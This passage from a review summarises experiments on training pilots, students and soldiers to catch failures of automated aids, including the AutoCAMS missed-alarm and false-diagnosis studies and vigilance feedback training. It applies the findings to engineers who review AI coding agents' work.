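Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had to work through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, meant to simulate navigation and radio duties. The result is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer who has no other task and checks the work independently. It does suggest that adding a busy colleague to a review won't make up for the first person's inattention. A companion experiment with professional pilots also found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews, although it included no solo pilots for comparison.

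### Training for the unexpected

After noticing a failure, a pilot has to work out what has gone wrong while still flying the aircraft, and surprise makes this harder. In *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2024) describe how a surprised pilot's attention can narrow, so that the pilot keeps trying to confirm a mistaken idea of the situation instead of looking for other information.

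Conventional simulator training may leave pilots poorly prepared for this because they often know what is coming. A pilot who has practised an engine failure at the same point in the same take-off may have learned a response to that exercise, and may not recognise the problem in another form. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested unpredictable and varied scenarios in a 2018 simulator study, which TU Delft reported under the headline *Unpredictable training better prepares pilots for emergencies*. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* suggests that such scenarios could also weaken pilots' startle response to unforeseen events in flight, which fear intensifies. It calls for research on how pilots' expertise and experience affect their reactions.

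Later experiments at Delft applied the approach to autopilot failures, which makes them more relevant to supervision. Van Leeuwen (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, trained 20 private pilots for two hours in a full-motion simulator. All of them flew the same five failures, such as a blocked airspeed sensor, twice each. Ten pilots received the correct procedure before each failure. The other ten had no warning and had to diagnose the problem themselves. The instructor then explained it, and they flew it again.

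The pilots who had to diagnose the failures also learned a general strategy:

1. Notice that the autopilot is behaving abnormally.
2. Identify the faulty sensor or system.
3. Work out how the fault affects the autopilot.
4. Switch to another source of information if there is one, or otherwise to a simpler autopilot mode.

They then flew six test scenarios on the same day, four with new failures and two with failures they had practised. Van Leeuwen expected the problem-solving group to do better on the new failures and the procedure group to do better on the familiar ones. The averages differed in the expected direction on most measures, but none of the main comparisons was statistically significant. With ten pilots in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference.

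Neither group did better in every scenario. When satellite navigation failed without warning, the autopilot flew past its turning point. Three of the ten pilots trained in problem-solving ended up in the wrong place because they did not switch to radio navigation, compared with five of the ten trained in procedures. When the ailerons jammed, the problem-solving group reacted sooner (a median of 12 seconds against 31), but six of them could not say what had happened, compared with three in the procedure group. In a scenario both groups had practised, the autopilot detected a sensor failure and switched to the best remaining mode. Six of the problem-solving pilots then switched out of that mode, compared with one in the procedure group. Training people to investigate may also encourage them to intervene when they should not.

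The training may have been too hard. The problem-solving group found that it took much more effort, and they solved only 42% of the practice failures on their own. Several pilots were already struggling with the autopilot before anything went wrong in the test. Van Leeuwen recommended more training time and more focus on failures that trigger no alarm, because the two groups handled failures with a clear warning similarly.

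A larger experiment gave a more favourable result. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) trained 45 general aviation pilots and had one group diagnose failures without foreknowledge or guidance. Sepulcri (2024), in *Determining the Effects of Performance Pressure on Learning During Recurrent Pilot Training*, takes the findings to mean that pilots learn an autopilot's logic best by exploring it, rather than through procedures and rote instruction. Van Leeuwen and colleagues write only that exploratory training "may help" pilots transfer what they learn to operational practice.

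Sepulcri then tested whether being judged during training would spoil the benefit, since a pilot who fears a bad report might stick to familiar autopilot modes. Seventeen pilots with airline licences learned an unfamiliar autopilot in the same simulator, nine of them with prompts meant to put them under pressure. The prompts raised their anxiety but had no significant effect on how they explored the autopilot or how they did in the test. Because the groups were so small, this is only weak evidence that companies can assess and train people in the same session without losing the benefit.

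These Delft experiments provide much less evidence about how surprise training affects complacency than about how it affects diagnosis. In the 2020 experiment, the pilots had just spent two hours dealing with failures, and every test flight contained another one, so they had good reason to watch for failures. By comparison, Dutch airline pilots experience an automation surprise about three times a year, according to a survey that van Leeuwen cites. A fairer test of monitoring would put one failure among many uneventful flights, some weeks after the training, and would also count how often pilots intervened when the autopilot was working properly.

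### What airlines teach about monitoring

Airline crews divide the work so that one pilot flies while the other monitors the flight path and speaks up about deviations. Regulators have long worried about how well this works with modern autopilots. A review by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, drew on incident reports from 2002 and 2003 and interviews with training staff. It found much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation. It also found that the automation's high reliability made the new task of monitoring harder, a pattern Parasuraman and colleagues had produced in the laboratory a decade earlier.

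Official guidance has since moved some way towards the kind of training tested at Delft. European rules encourage airlines to cover startle and surprise in pilots' recurring refresher training, along with crew resource management, which teaches communication and teamwork in the cockpit. International bodies also promote evidence-based training and competency-based training. Mohrmann (2026) explains in *Solving the Brittleness Problem* that these programmes reflect pilots' need to respond more effectively to complex situations. But they exist alongside much older performance standards based on compliance, error reduction and consistency. Sepulcri similarly complains that refresher training can become a box-ticking exercise in which pilots memorise procedures without showing that they understand the aircraft's systems.

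There is little evidence that such programmes improve monitoring in service. Vlaskamp and colleagues studied how much airline pilots felt they had benefited from a method for managing startle and surprise. Pilots can say whether they used a method on the job, but they cannot report deviations they failed to notice. Surveys of automation surprises have the same limitation. Van Leeuwen describes a surprise as a conflict with the automation that the pilot detects but does not understand, so these surveys leave out the failures that pilots missed. To find out whether their monitoring training worked, airlines would have to plant failures in otherwise routine simulator sessions and count how many the crews noticed.

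## Practising with an aid that makes mistakes

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology made an aid fail during training to test whether people who had dealt with its mistakes would check it more carefully afterwards. Dietrich Manzey took part in all of these experiments and also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that gives the main reason to doubt that training helps. The experiments found a narrow benefit, which is more encouraging than the review's bluntest statements about training.

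### A spacecraft with a fallible aid

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within a target range. Occasionally a part fails, such as a leaking valve or a sensor that misreads. An automated aid then turns on a master alarm, diagnoses the fault and, in most versions, lists the steps for handling it. The operator orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

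The aid can miss a fault and raise no alarm, which can lead to an omission error. It can also raise the alarm but name the wrong fault, which can lead to a commission error.

Operators can catch both failures because they can check tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes themselves. These readings are hidden until the operator clicks on them and disappear after ten seconds, so the computer's log shows what each person looked at and when. Operators also have two side tasks that divide their attention, recording a carbon dioxide reading every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random.

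The researchers use the log to measure checking directly. For the alarm, they count how many readings a person opens per minute while the aid reports nothing wrong. For each diagnosis, they work out in advance which readings are relevant, then calculate the share of these that the person opened before ordering a repair.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguishes readings that are merely useful from those needed to confirm a diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two actions that showed which of two similar faults was present. Over a session, participants opened fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93% of the necessary ones. Counting all the useful readings would have made them look careless, when they had mostly learned to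 check efficiently. Counting the files opened could likewise underrate a code reviewer who has learned which files matter.

Participants checked less thoroughly when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, people whose aid also carried out the repair missed the most steps. They usually opened the readings but skipped the extra actions.

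### Training with missed alarms

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared experiencing a diagnostic aid's failures with being warned about them. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred.

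All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten faults correctly for half of them. For the others, it missed two. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults.

Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

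| | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups (p < 0.01). The experienced group also opened more readings, though that difference was only just statistically significant. This suggests that they did better because they looked at the system more often when nothing prompted them to.

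This result matters because Skitka's lesson on automation bias had not reduced omission errors. However, the two experiments used different tasks. Every AutoCAMS participant had received a warning, so the comparison shows what experience adds to a warning but can't show that the warning was useless.

It also cannot separate the effect of the missed alarms from the effect of the feedback. A trainee who overlooks a missed alarm may learn nothing from it until someone points it out, so a course on this kind of failure probably needs both missed alarms and feedback.

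The warned-only group caught up after a single miss. The second miss was probably no easier to spot, because the experienced group overlooked it just as often as the first. The warned-only students seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from the training.

Part of the value of training is that engineers meet the first failure where it does no harm. If they have to learn from the first failure at work, it could be one that destroys customer records. Learning on the job also depends on finding out that something went wrong. In AutoCAMS, a neglected fault soon pushes a cabin reading out of range. A silent defect in software might go unnoticed for months, and by then the engineer may have approved hundreds of other changes in the same way.

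### The benefit depends on the type of failure

Practice with missed alarms did not make the students more careful about diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking the aid's output. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, about 74% of all participants followed it, with no difference between the groups.

The equal error rates are weaker evidence than the results from the first nine faults. By the fourteenth fault, the warned-only group had also seen the aid miss two faults, so both groups had some experience of failure. During the first nine, only one group had experienced missed alarms, yet the two groups checked diagnoses equally. With a sample of 23, the study could still have missed a modest difference. But it is striking how many people accepted the false diagnosis shortly after the aid had missed two faults.

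Bahner and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which trainees encountered false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. These trainees later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that the aid might fail, but they checked the system no more often while the aid reported no fault. Because the second finding came from an exploratory analysis, the laboratory went on to test missed alarms directly.

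Together, the experiments suggest that people judge each of an aid's functions more or less separately. Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable, because calibrated trust depends on it, but note that it conflicts with an earlier finding by Muir and Moray (1996) that distrust spreads from one function to another. If people do judge functions separately, a course has to include failures of every function that trainees will rely on. Engineers who have practised only with an agent that breaks the build may be no more careful when it misstates the cause of a bug.

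People who rejected the false diagnosis had checked more thoroughly beforehand, opening an average of 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. People who followed the false diagnosis were no more likely to overlook a missed alarm, so a test of how well someone checks diagnoses would be a poor guide to how well they watch for missed alarms, and vice versa.

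A later process-control experiment was a harder test of the idea of specificity. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with automation that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they encountered both kinds of failure in three hours of testing. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a false diagnosis, which suggests that practising with one type of failure still leaves people vulnerable to the other. The week's gap makes this result more useful than one from a same-day test.

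### One early failure

A trainee may not need to see the aid fail many times. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), gave 88 engineering students two practice sessions and then had them work with an aid that diagnosed faults and carried out repairs once they approved. All the students were told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the working session was false. The aid was then correct 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave a false diagnosis at the end. Manzey and colleagues report the same 88 people as their second experiment, so their paper is not a replication.

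| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure reduced commission errors by more than three-quarters, though the evidence is less firm than the size of that reduction suggests. The researchers' test gave p < 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p = 0.049 on the same figures.

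Nearly all of the difference also came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the count was 3 errors against 2. The protection may have largely worn off within two hours, or there may be too few errors to detect it. The researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with only 11 errors in total, they had little chance of finding one.

The checking data suggest that the effect lasted. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early on opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not close over the two hours. The gap was small, however, because even students who had never seen the aid fail checked most of what they needed to.

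Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the extra checking continued. In the experiment with a one-week gap, the differences in trust that training had produced also disappeared during the test. A questionnaire about trust at the end of a course is therefore a poor way to find out whether the course worked, because people may still be acting on the lesson after its effect on their trust has faded.

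These results look better than those for programmers, whose extra caution after a visible failure seemed to vanish after one correct task. This may be partly because the AutoCAMS students had already met the kind of error they later faced, a false diagnosis. The programmers first saw a failure that automatic checks had flagged, then faced defects that the checks could not detect. The AutoCAMS students had also practised verifying each diagnosis, so when they became more cautious they knew what to check.

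### Checking without noticing

Some people look at every reading they need and still accept a false diagnosis. In the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the evidence that disproved it.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 of 56 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a false one. Eighteen of the 42 accepted the false diagnosis, although all had been told to check. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The students using the aid had received the same training in finding faults by hand, so they probably didn't lack the knowledge to identify it.

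Eleven of the 18 people who followed the false diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. The people who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept the pace they had used for correct diagnoses.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, and asked what the student had just looked at. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened them all, but four of those could not report correctly what they had seen. Three said that nitrogen was flowing at the normal rate, as it would have been if the aid were right, when the flow was actually much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the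 diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had opened.

The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Faulty memory could also explain it, because someone who has just accepted a diagnosis might misremember a reading as matching it. Asking at once reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, and the evidence from the questions comes from only four people. The reading times in the first experiment make the researchers' explanation more plausible, since those students showed no sign of surprise at what they read.

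Five programmers in the coding experiment likewise judged output to be correct when it exposed the agent's error. In both cases, a supervisor could complete and document every required check and still miss the error. A team that requires engineers to open every changed file or run a fixed list of tests can verify that they did so, but not that they noticed anything.

Trainers could borrow the AutoCAMS researchers' method by stopping an exercise at random and asking trainees what they have just read. The researchers used these questions only to explain errors, so their experiment does not show whether regular questioning would improve attention. It also can't show whether an early failure makes people look more attentively or just open more readings. Only two of the students who had experienced an early failure followed the final false diagnosis, which is too few to compare.

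### Which mistakes to practise with, and when

If a course has time for only a few failures, more of them should probably involve wrong advice than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants in another process-control simulation got used to an aid that was always right. The aid then disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. The group without advice took longer and made only somewhat less accurate diagnoses, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

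It is easier to notice that an aid is gone than that it has missed a fault, so this is not quite the same comparison as in AutoCAMS. But the experiment with the one-week gap included faults that the aid missed, and operators again made many more errors after a false diagnosis than after a miss. Similarly, by the end of the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of participants were overlooking missed faults, while three-quarters followed the false diagnosis.

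Even so, it isn't safe to leave missed alarms out of a course, since eight out of ten warned students overlooked the first one. The difficulty of either type also depends on the particular fault. Reichenbach and colleagues report that between 20% and 75% of participants in the laboratory's earlier experiments followed a false diagnosis. That range is nearly as wide as the one between the easiest and hardest defects in the coding experiment.

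Participants in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) trusted an imperfect collision alarm less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. They used the alarm while driving a simulated farm vehicle and doing a separate tracking task by hand. The alarm made errors throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second half.

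A course that ends with a series of dramatic failures may therefore leave engineers with too low an opinion of the agent. If the failures come near the start and a long stretch of good work follows, engineers have time to form a more accurate opinion. Reichenbach and colleagues used that order, and their students kept checking after their trust recovered. However, Sanchez measured reactions within a session, so the results don't show which order makes people better at catching errors weeks later.

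Sanchez also found that reliance on the alarm developed differently depending on whether it gave false warnings or missed obstacles. This further supports specificity, in a task that has little in common with running a life-support system.

### The risk of teaching distrust

Planted failures make an aid look less reliable than it would in ordinary use. In the missed-alarm experiment, though, the aid failed about as often in training (2 of 10 faults) as in the test (3 of 14), so training gave the trainees a fair idea of what to expect. A course for engineers would have to plant failures more often than they occur at work, or trainees would see very few. An engineer who sees an agent fail in one exercise out of five might then spend far too long checking an agent that fails once in a hundred tasks.

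People may already tend to distrust aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research showing that decision makers often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect automation to be flawless and give its errors too much weight. Like Skitka's students, people with a low opinion of an aid may still not check carefully.

Students working with the AutoCAMS aid diagnosed nearly 100% of ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those who worked by hand throughout, and they were also faster. An operator who learned to distrust and ignore the aid would lose those benefits to avoid one rare mistake.

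The choice of failures can make this worse. In two target-detection experiments, people whose aid made mistakes on easy cases disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they could have used its help. Their decision threshold shifted, and they performed worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult cases. If an agent misspells a variable name in a training exercise, engineers might distrust its analysis of a subtle concurrency bug, even if it is good at concurrency. It is probably better to plant failures where the real system tends to fail, and to tell trainees which tasks it handles well.

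The AutoCAMS results give some grounds for optimism. Students who had met an early failure opened more of the necessary readings but did not take significantly longer to check a diagnosis. They became more careful by gathering evidence rather than simply refusing advice more often. Learning to doubt only the function that fails also helps, because the trainee can still rely on others that work.

But these results do not show that the training improved sensitivity. The researchers counted how many people accepted a false diagnosis but did not report how often trained and untrained people overruled a correct one. Some of the improvement could therefore be a shift in the response criterion.

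### From students to working engineers

The AutoCAMS participants were engineering students, mostly men in their twenties, who worked for a few hours for a fixed payment. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that overreliance normally develops over months or years, while laboratory experiments have to induce it in an afternoon. Age may also matter, because Sanchez found that older adults took longer to adjust to an aid's pattern of errors. Two failures might therefore not be enough for everyone.

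The students were also unusually well prepared to check the aid. They had spent hours practising manual diagnosis of a small set of faults, each with recognisable symptoms, and Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only those who passed a test. Seeing the aid fail may have worked by prompting them to use a skill they already had. An engineer who approves code in an unfamiliar language can become just as wary after a failure but still not know where to look for errors.

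Workload could weaken the lesson further. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier judgement of it. Its participants had only one task, so the idea is untested there. In the missed-alarm experiment, the students who had only been warned did learn from a failure while doing three tasks. But if the idea holds over longer periods, engineers who supervise several agents at once may be slow to notice that a new model fails in different places from the one they trained with. They would then need new practice failures, chosen from the new model's mistakes, when the model changes.

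## Feedback training for long monitoring tasks

The students who practised with missed alarms in AutoCAMS also heard how well they had detected faults, and the programmers in the coding experiment saw their results between rounds. Both groups did better afterwards, but neither experiment could show how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Vigilance researchers have studied that question since at least the 1960s. Usually, one group practises with knowledge of results and another without it, and then both take a test without feedback.

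Feedback training could raise detection overall, slow the decline during a session, or improve performance on a different task. Each of these outcomes needs separate evidence. In many experiments, people detected more targets after feedback training but still got worse as the session went on.

### The task and the decline

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, used a typical vigilance task. A grey 0, D or backward D flashed on a patterned background for 40 milliseconds, about once a second. Students pressed the space bar only when they saw a 0. A nine-minute session contained 450 characters, including 75 zeros.

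Even in so short a session, the hit rate of students who received no feedback fell by about 13 percentage points, and in an 18-minute version it fell by about 23. Both figures are straight-line estimates from the researchers' statistical models. Other tasks produce a slower decline. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

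A falling hit rate can reflect either lower sensitivity or a stricter response criterion, and Robison and colleagues found both. The students became worse at telling zeros from the other characters and more reluctant to press the key. People may grow reluctant because they learn during the session how rare the targets are, a problem baggage screeners face in a more extreme form. McCarley and Yamani, whose experiment Robison and colleagues describe, attributed most of the decline to the stricter criterion.

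### Two explanations and what they predict

One explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest can restore. In support of this view, the decline is steeper when targets are harder to distinguish, and people report feeling tired and stressed after a session.

The other explanation, under-stimulation, is that the task is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. In a more recent version, which Robison and colleagues call resource sharing, people's mental capacity stays the same but they gradually devote more of it to other things. Experiments in which rewards for good performance improved vigilance support this account.

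The two explanations have different consequences for training. If people run out of a resource, feedback might make them try harder, but their detection should still decline just as quickly. An employer would then do better to schedule breaks. If people's attention is drifting, anything that keeps it on the task could slow the decline. But a course might still fail to produce a lasting benefit, because the feedback itself may make the task more stimulating, and it stops when the course ends.

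### Training with feedback and testing without it

In an early experiment on monitoring visual displays, Adams and Humes (1963) found that feedback improved performance and that the benefit carried over to testing without feedback. But according to Robison and colleagues, performance declined during a session about as much with feedback as without.

Joel Warm and colleagues found a similar pattern in a reaction-time task. The researchers told some participants whenever a response was their fastest so far, and others whenever it was their slowest. In a later test without feedback, both groups did better than people who had never received any, but performance still declined over time in all three groups.

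Feedback training also works in a more realistic setting. In *The Effect Of Knowledge Of Results For Training Vigilance* (2012), Teo, Schmidt and colleagues had people look out for improvised explosive devices in a video game. Those who trained with feedback did better during training and in a later test without it. The research group later ran four experiments with students and soldiers, and feedback training helped both. However, Robison and colleagues note that soldiers trained this way still showed a vigilance decrement in the test. In *The Effects Of Feedback In Vigilance Training* (2013), Teo and colleagues found that feedback had no substantial effect on workload or stress.

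A lasting overall gain is valuable even if detection still declines during a session. Suppose training raises an engineer's detection rate at the start of a session from 60% to 75%, and both trained and untrained engineers lose 15 points by the end. The trained engineer finishes at 60%, where the untrained one began. But an employer who responded to the improvement by scheduling longer sessions could lose the entire gain.

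Robison and colleagues cite 13 papers in which feedback improved vigilance and four in which it did not, with one paper on both lists. Practice may also account for some of the apparent effect of training. Fraulini, Perez and colleagues (2017) compared practice, feedback and a combination of the two in *A Preliminary Study Examining Novel Training Paradigms For Vigilance*. Practice raised sensitivity during training, but the later test showed only a trend towards higher sensitivity.

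Differences between people can also be mistaken for effects of training. *The Effect Of Video Game Play On Performance In A Vigilance Task* (Schmidt, Teo and colleagues, 2012) found that video game players did better than non-players whether or not they had trained with feedback. Games may improve attention, or people with good attention may be more likely to play them. A voluntary training course could likewise look effective because people with good attention are more likely to sign up.

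### Feedback can make people too reluctant to respond

*Training For Vigilance* (Szalma, Hancock and colleagues, 2006, *Human Factors*) compared continuous feedback, feedback on a partial schedule and no feedback. Feedback made participants more reluctant to report a target but did not increase their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from other items.

The researchers also measured the reliability of a monitor's decisions in two ways. Positive predictive power is the share of flagged items that are targets, and negative predictive power is the share of unflagged items that are harmless. Feedback improved positive predictive power but worsened negative predictive power. The partial schedule had the same effect as the continuous one, so giving more feedback would not have prevented this decline.

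Suppose the engineer in the earlier example became more reluctant to flag changes, with no gain in sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 5%. The hit rate would then fall from 40% to about 27%.

| | Before | More reluctant to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, of 10 | 4 | 2.7 |
| False alarms, of 190 | 19 | 9.5 |
| Positive predictive power | 17% | 22% |
| Negative predictive power | 96.6% | 96.1% |

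The engineer's colleagues might welcome the change, because more of the flags would be worth investigating. But the engineer would also miss about 7.3 faults instead of 6, an increase of more than a fifth. Negative predictive power falls only slightly because faults are rare. The hypothetical suspicion course had the opposite effect, and this change is the more dangerous of the two when a missed fault could wipe a database.

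Largely the same team got a better result with a different task in another paper from the same year, also called *Training for vigilance*. Szalma, Hancock and colleagues had 110 students watch a simulated chemical process for 30 minutes. Lines joined four readings into a shape, and the students had to spot the shapes that signalled a dangerous combination of pressure, temperature and flow. A recorded voice announced correct detections to one group, false alarms to another and misses to a third. A fourth group heard all three kinds of feedback, and a fifth received no feedback on accuracy.

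The researchers measured sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Students who heard all three kinds of feedback averaged 0.92 and those who heard only about correct detections averaged 0.89, compared with 0.81 for those without feedback. Hearing only about misses or only about false alarms did not reliably improve sensitivity. The four feedback groups did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment does not show which kind is best. Students who received all three kinds again became more reluctant to respond. Sensitivity did not steadily decline in any group, so the experiment could not test whether feedback slows such a decline.

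In 1985, Dittmar, Warm and Dember also found no improvement from feedback about misses alone, but feedback about false alarms did help. Szalma and colleagues suggest that being told about a miss is less useful because the person did not respond to anything, so they cannot connect the feedback with something they noticed. Engineers often get this kind of feedback at work, when a change they approved turns out to be broken. In a course, trainers could also confirm the faults engineers find and point out sound code they wrongly flag. When trainees miss a fault, showing them the faulty line would probably help.

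### Periodic scores and cognitive ability

Robison and colleagues tested whether feedback during the task could slow the decline. All students had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. During the pause, one group saw their accuracy on the block they had just finished, while the other saw only a countdown. Both groups got the same rest, so under the depletion account they should decline equally.

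| | Fall in hit rate, no feedback | Fall in hit rate, feedback | Fall in d', no feedback | Fall in d', feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes, 595 students | 13 points | 2 points | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 18 minutes, 99 students | 23 points | 7 points | 1.1 | 0.5 |

These estimates, also from the researchers' models, support the under-stimulation account. Feedback clearly slowed the decline, but Robison and colleagues overstate the result when they write at one point that it eliminated the decline in both experiments. In the longer experiment, students who received feedback still got significantly worse. In the shorter one, they improved after seeing their first score and then lost some of that improvement.

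A third experiment was designed to test whether the benefit depends on continued feedback. Of 281 students, one group received scores throughout an 18-minute session, another only during the first half, and a third not at all. If feedback had taught students to track their own performance, the first-half group should have stayed ahead of the group that received none. But feedback had no effect even while students were receiving it, so whether a benefit from periodic scores would last after they stop is still unknown. In the older experiments with a separate test, some of the overall gain remained after feedback ended, in some cases on another day.

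The students in the third experiment attended a more selective university, Notre Dame, and scored much higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. When Robison and colleagues took these scores into account, they found that feedback helped students with the lowest scores most and those with the highest hardly at all. They had not planned this analysis, and the experiment had moved to a new laboratory, so something other than fluid intelligence may explain why the effect disappeared.

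If ability is the explanation, many engineers might gain little from periodic scores on a task this simple. But the strongest students gained little because they already performed well without feedback. Programmers in the coding experiment missed most of the silent defects, so they had far more room to improve.

#### Why a score might help

The score may work by showing people that their performance is declining. Robison and colleagues suggest that people do not always notice this themselves, and that those with higher fluid intelligence may notice sooner. This would fit the coding experiment, where programmers were usually confident about the defects they missed. Motivation seems a weaker explanation, because students in the third experiment reported losing motivation at the same rate with or without scores. But the scores did not improve those students' performance either, so this result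 does not explain the gains in the first two experiments.

Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of the information in feedback from its effect on motivation. Participants watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and responded when the digits were equal or differed by one. Some saw whether each response was right and how many milliseconds it had taken. Others saw a happy or an angry face. The detailed feedback made people faster than those who received no feedback, but the faces did not. Neither improved accuracy. Participants got better over the session instead of declining, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy. Diaz and Hancock also cite a systematic review which found that feedback on speed tends to reduce accuracy, while feedback on accuracy tends to slow people down. A course for engineers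 should therefore probably not score them on how quickly they finish a review.

However, Robison and colleagues cite experiments in which false feedback, unrelated to how people were doing, also improved vigilance. In another experiment, asking people to judge their own performance reduced the decline in vigilance about as much as objective feedback did. Engineers could pause to judge their own checking even when nobody knows which changes are faulty. The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to their misses than their confidence was. But the evidence that such self-ratings help people stay alert comes from much simpler tasks.

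### Mindfulness training for soldiers

Some trainers try to strengthen attention without teaching people about the targets. In *The Effects of Short-Form Mindfulness Training on the Vigilance Decrement*, Tsukahara, Schwartzman and colleagues (2025) studied US Army soldiers in intensive military training. An eight-hour mindfulness course over four weeks was taken by 161 soldiers, while 71 took no course. Before and after, the soldiers did a 20-minute attention task in which people press a key for almost every item and hold back for a rare one.

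The soldiers who took the course got worse over the four weeks, but by less than those who did not. The course therefore seems to have protected their attention during a demanding period rather than improved it. It did not slow the decline within a session compared with the untrained group.

Among soldiers who took the course, those who practised more had a smaller decline at the end. Tsukahara and colleagues interpret this as practice protecting against the decline, but the soldiers chose how much to practise, and those who found it easier to concentrate or were less exhausted may have practised more. The comparison group also had no alternative course, so some of the overall benefit could have come from expecting to improve or from time away from other duties.

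The choice of task is another limitation. Robison and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on this kind of task made people either faster or more accurate, but not both. The researchers who ran it concluded that scores reflect how people trade speed against accuracy more than how well they sustain attention. Mindfulness may be worth offering to engineers for other reasons, but these results are weak evidence that it would help them catch more faults late in a long session.

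### Transfer between unlike tasks

Earl Wiener argued in 1967 that training on one vigilance task should help with another, whatever each requires. If so, a company could train vigilance with any convenient game. *Intraclass and Interclass Transfer in Training for Vigilance* (Szalma, 1997) tested this idea by distinguishing comparison tasks from memory tasks. In a comparison task, everything needed for the judgement is on the screen, as when an engineer checks code against a specification in the next window. In a memory task, people compare what they see with a standard they remember, as when an engineer notices that a function doesn't follow the project's usual conventions.

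Szalma divided 96 students into six groups of 16. Each group trained for 24 minutes on one of three tasks, with or without feedback. Fifteen minutes later, everyone took the same 32-minute test without feedback, watching for pairs of lines that were out of alignment.

| Task during feedback training | Type of task | Sensitivity in the test, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Are two lines aligned? (same as the test) | Comparison | Higher |
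| Are two dots equally far from a disk? | Comparison | Higher |
| Is a single dot farther from a disk than usual? | Memory | No reliable difference |

Students who had trained by comparing dots did about as well as those who had trained on the test task itself, even though the test display looked quite different. Training on the memory task did not reliably help, although its display closely resembled the one with two dots. Transfer seems to have depended more on whether the tasks required similar judgements than on whether they looked alike.

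The failure to transfer is less certain than the successful transfer, because students who had trained on the memory task scored between the untrained group and the other two trained groups. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. In 1994, Becker, Warm and Dember found that training on a memory task helped somewhat with a comparison task, though less than training on the comparison task itself. They also found that training on the comparison task did not help with the memory task, a direction Szalma's experiment did not test.

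Students who had trained with feedback on either comparison task had higher sensitivity in the test, but they also carried over a greater reluctance to report a target. Sensitivity fell during the test in every group, even among students who had trained on exactly the same task.

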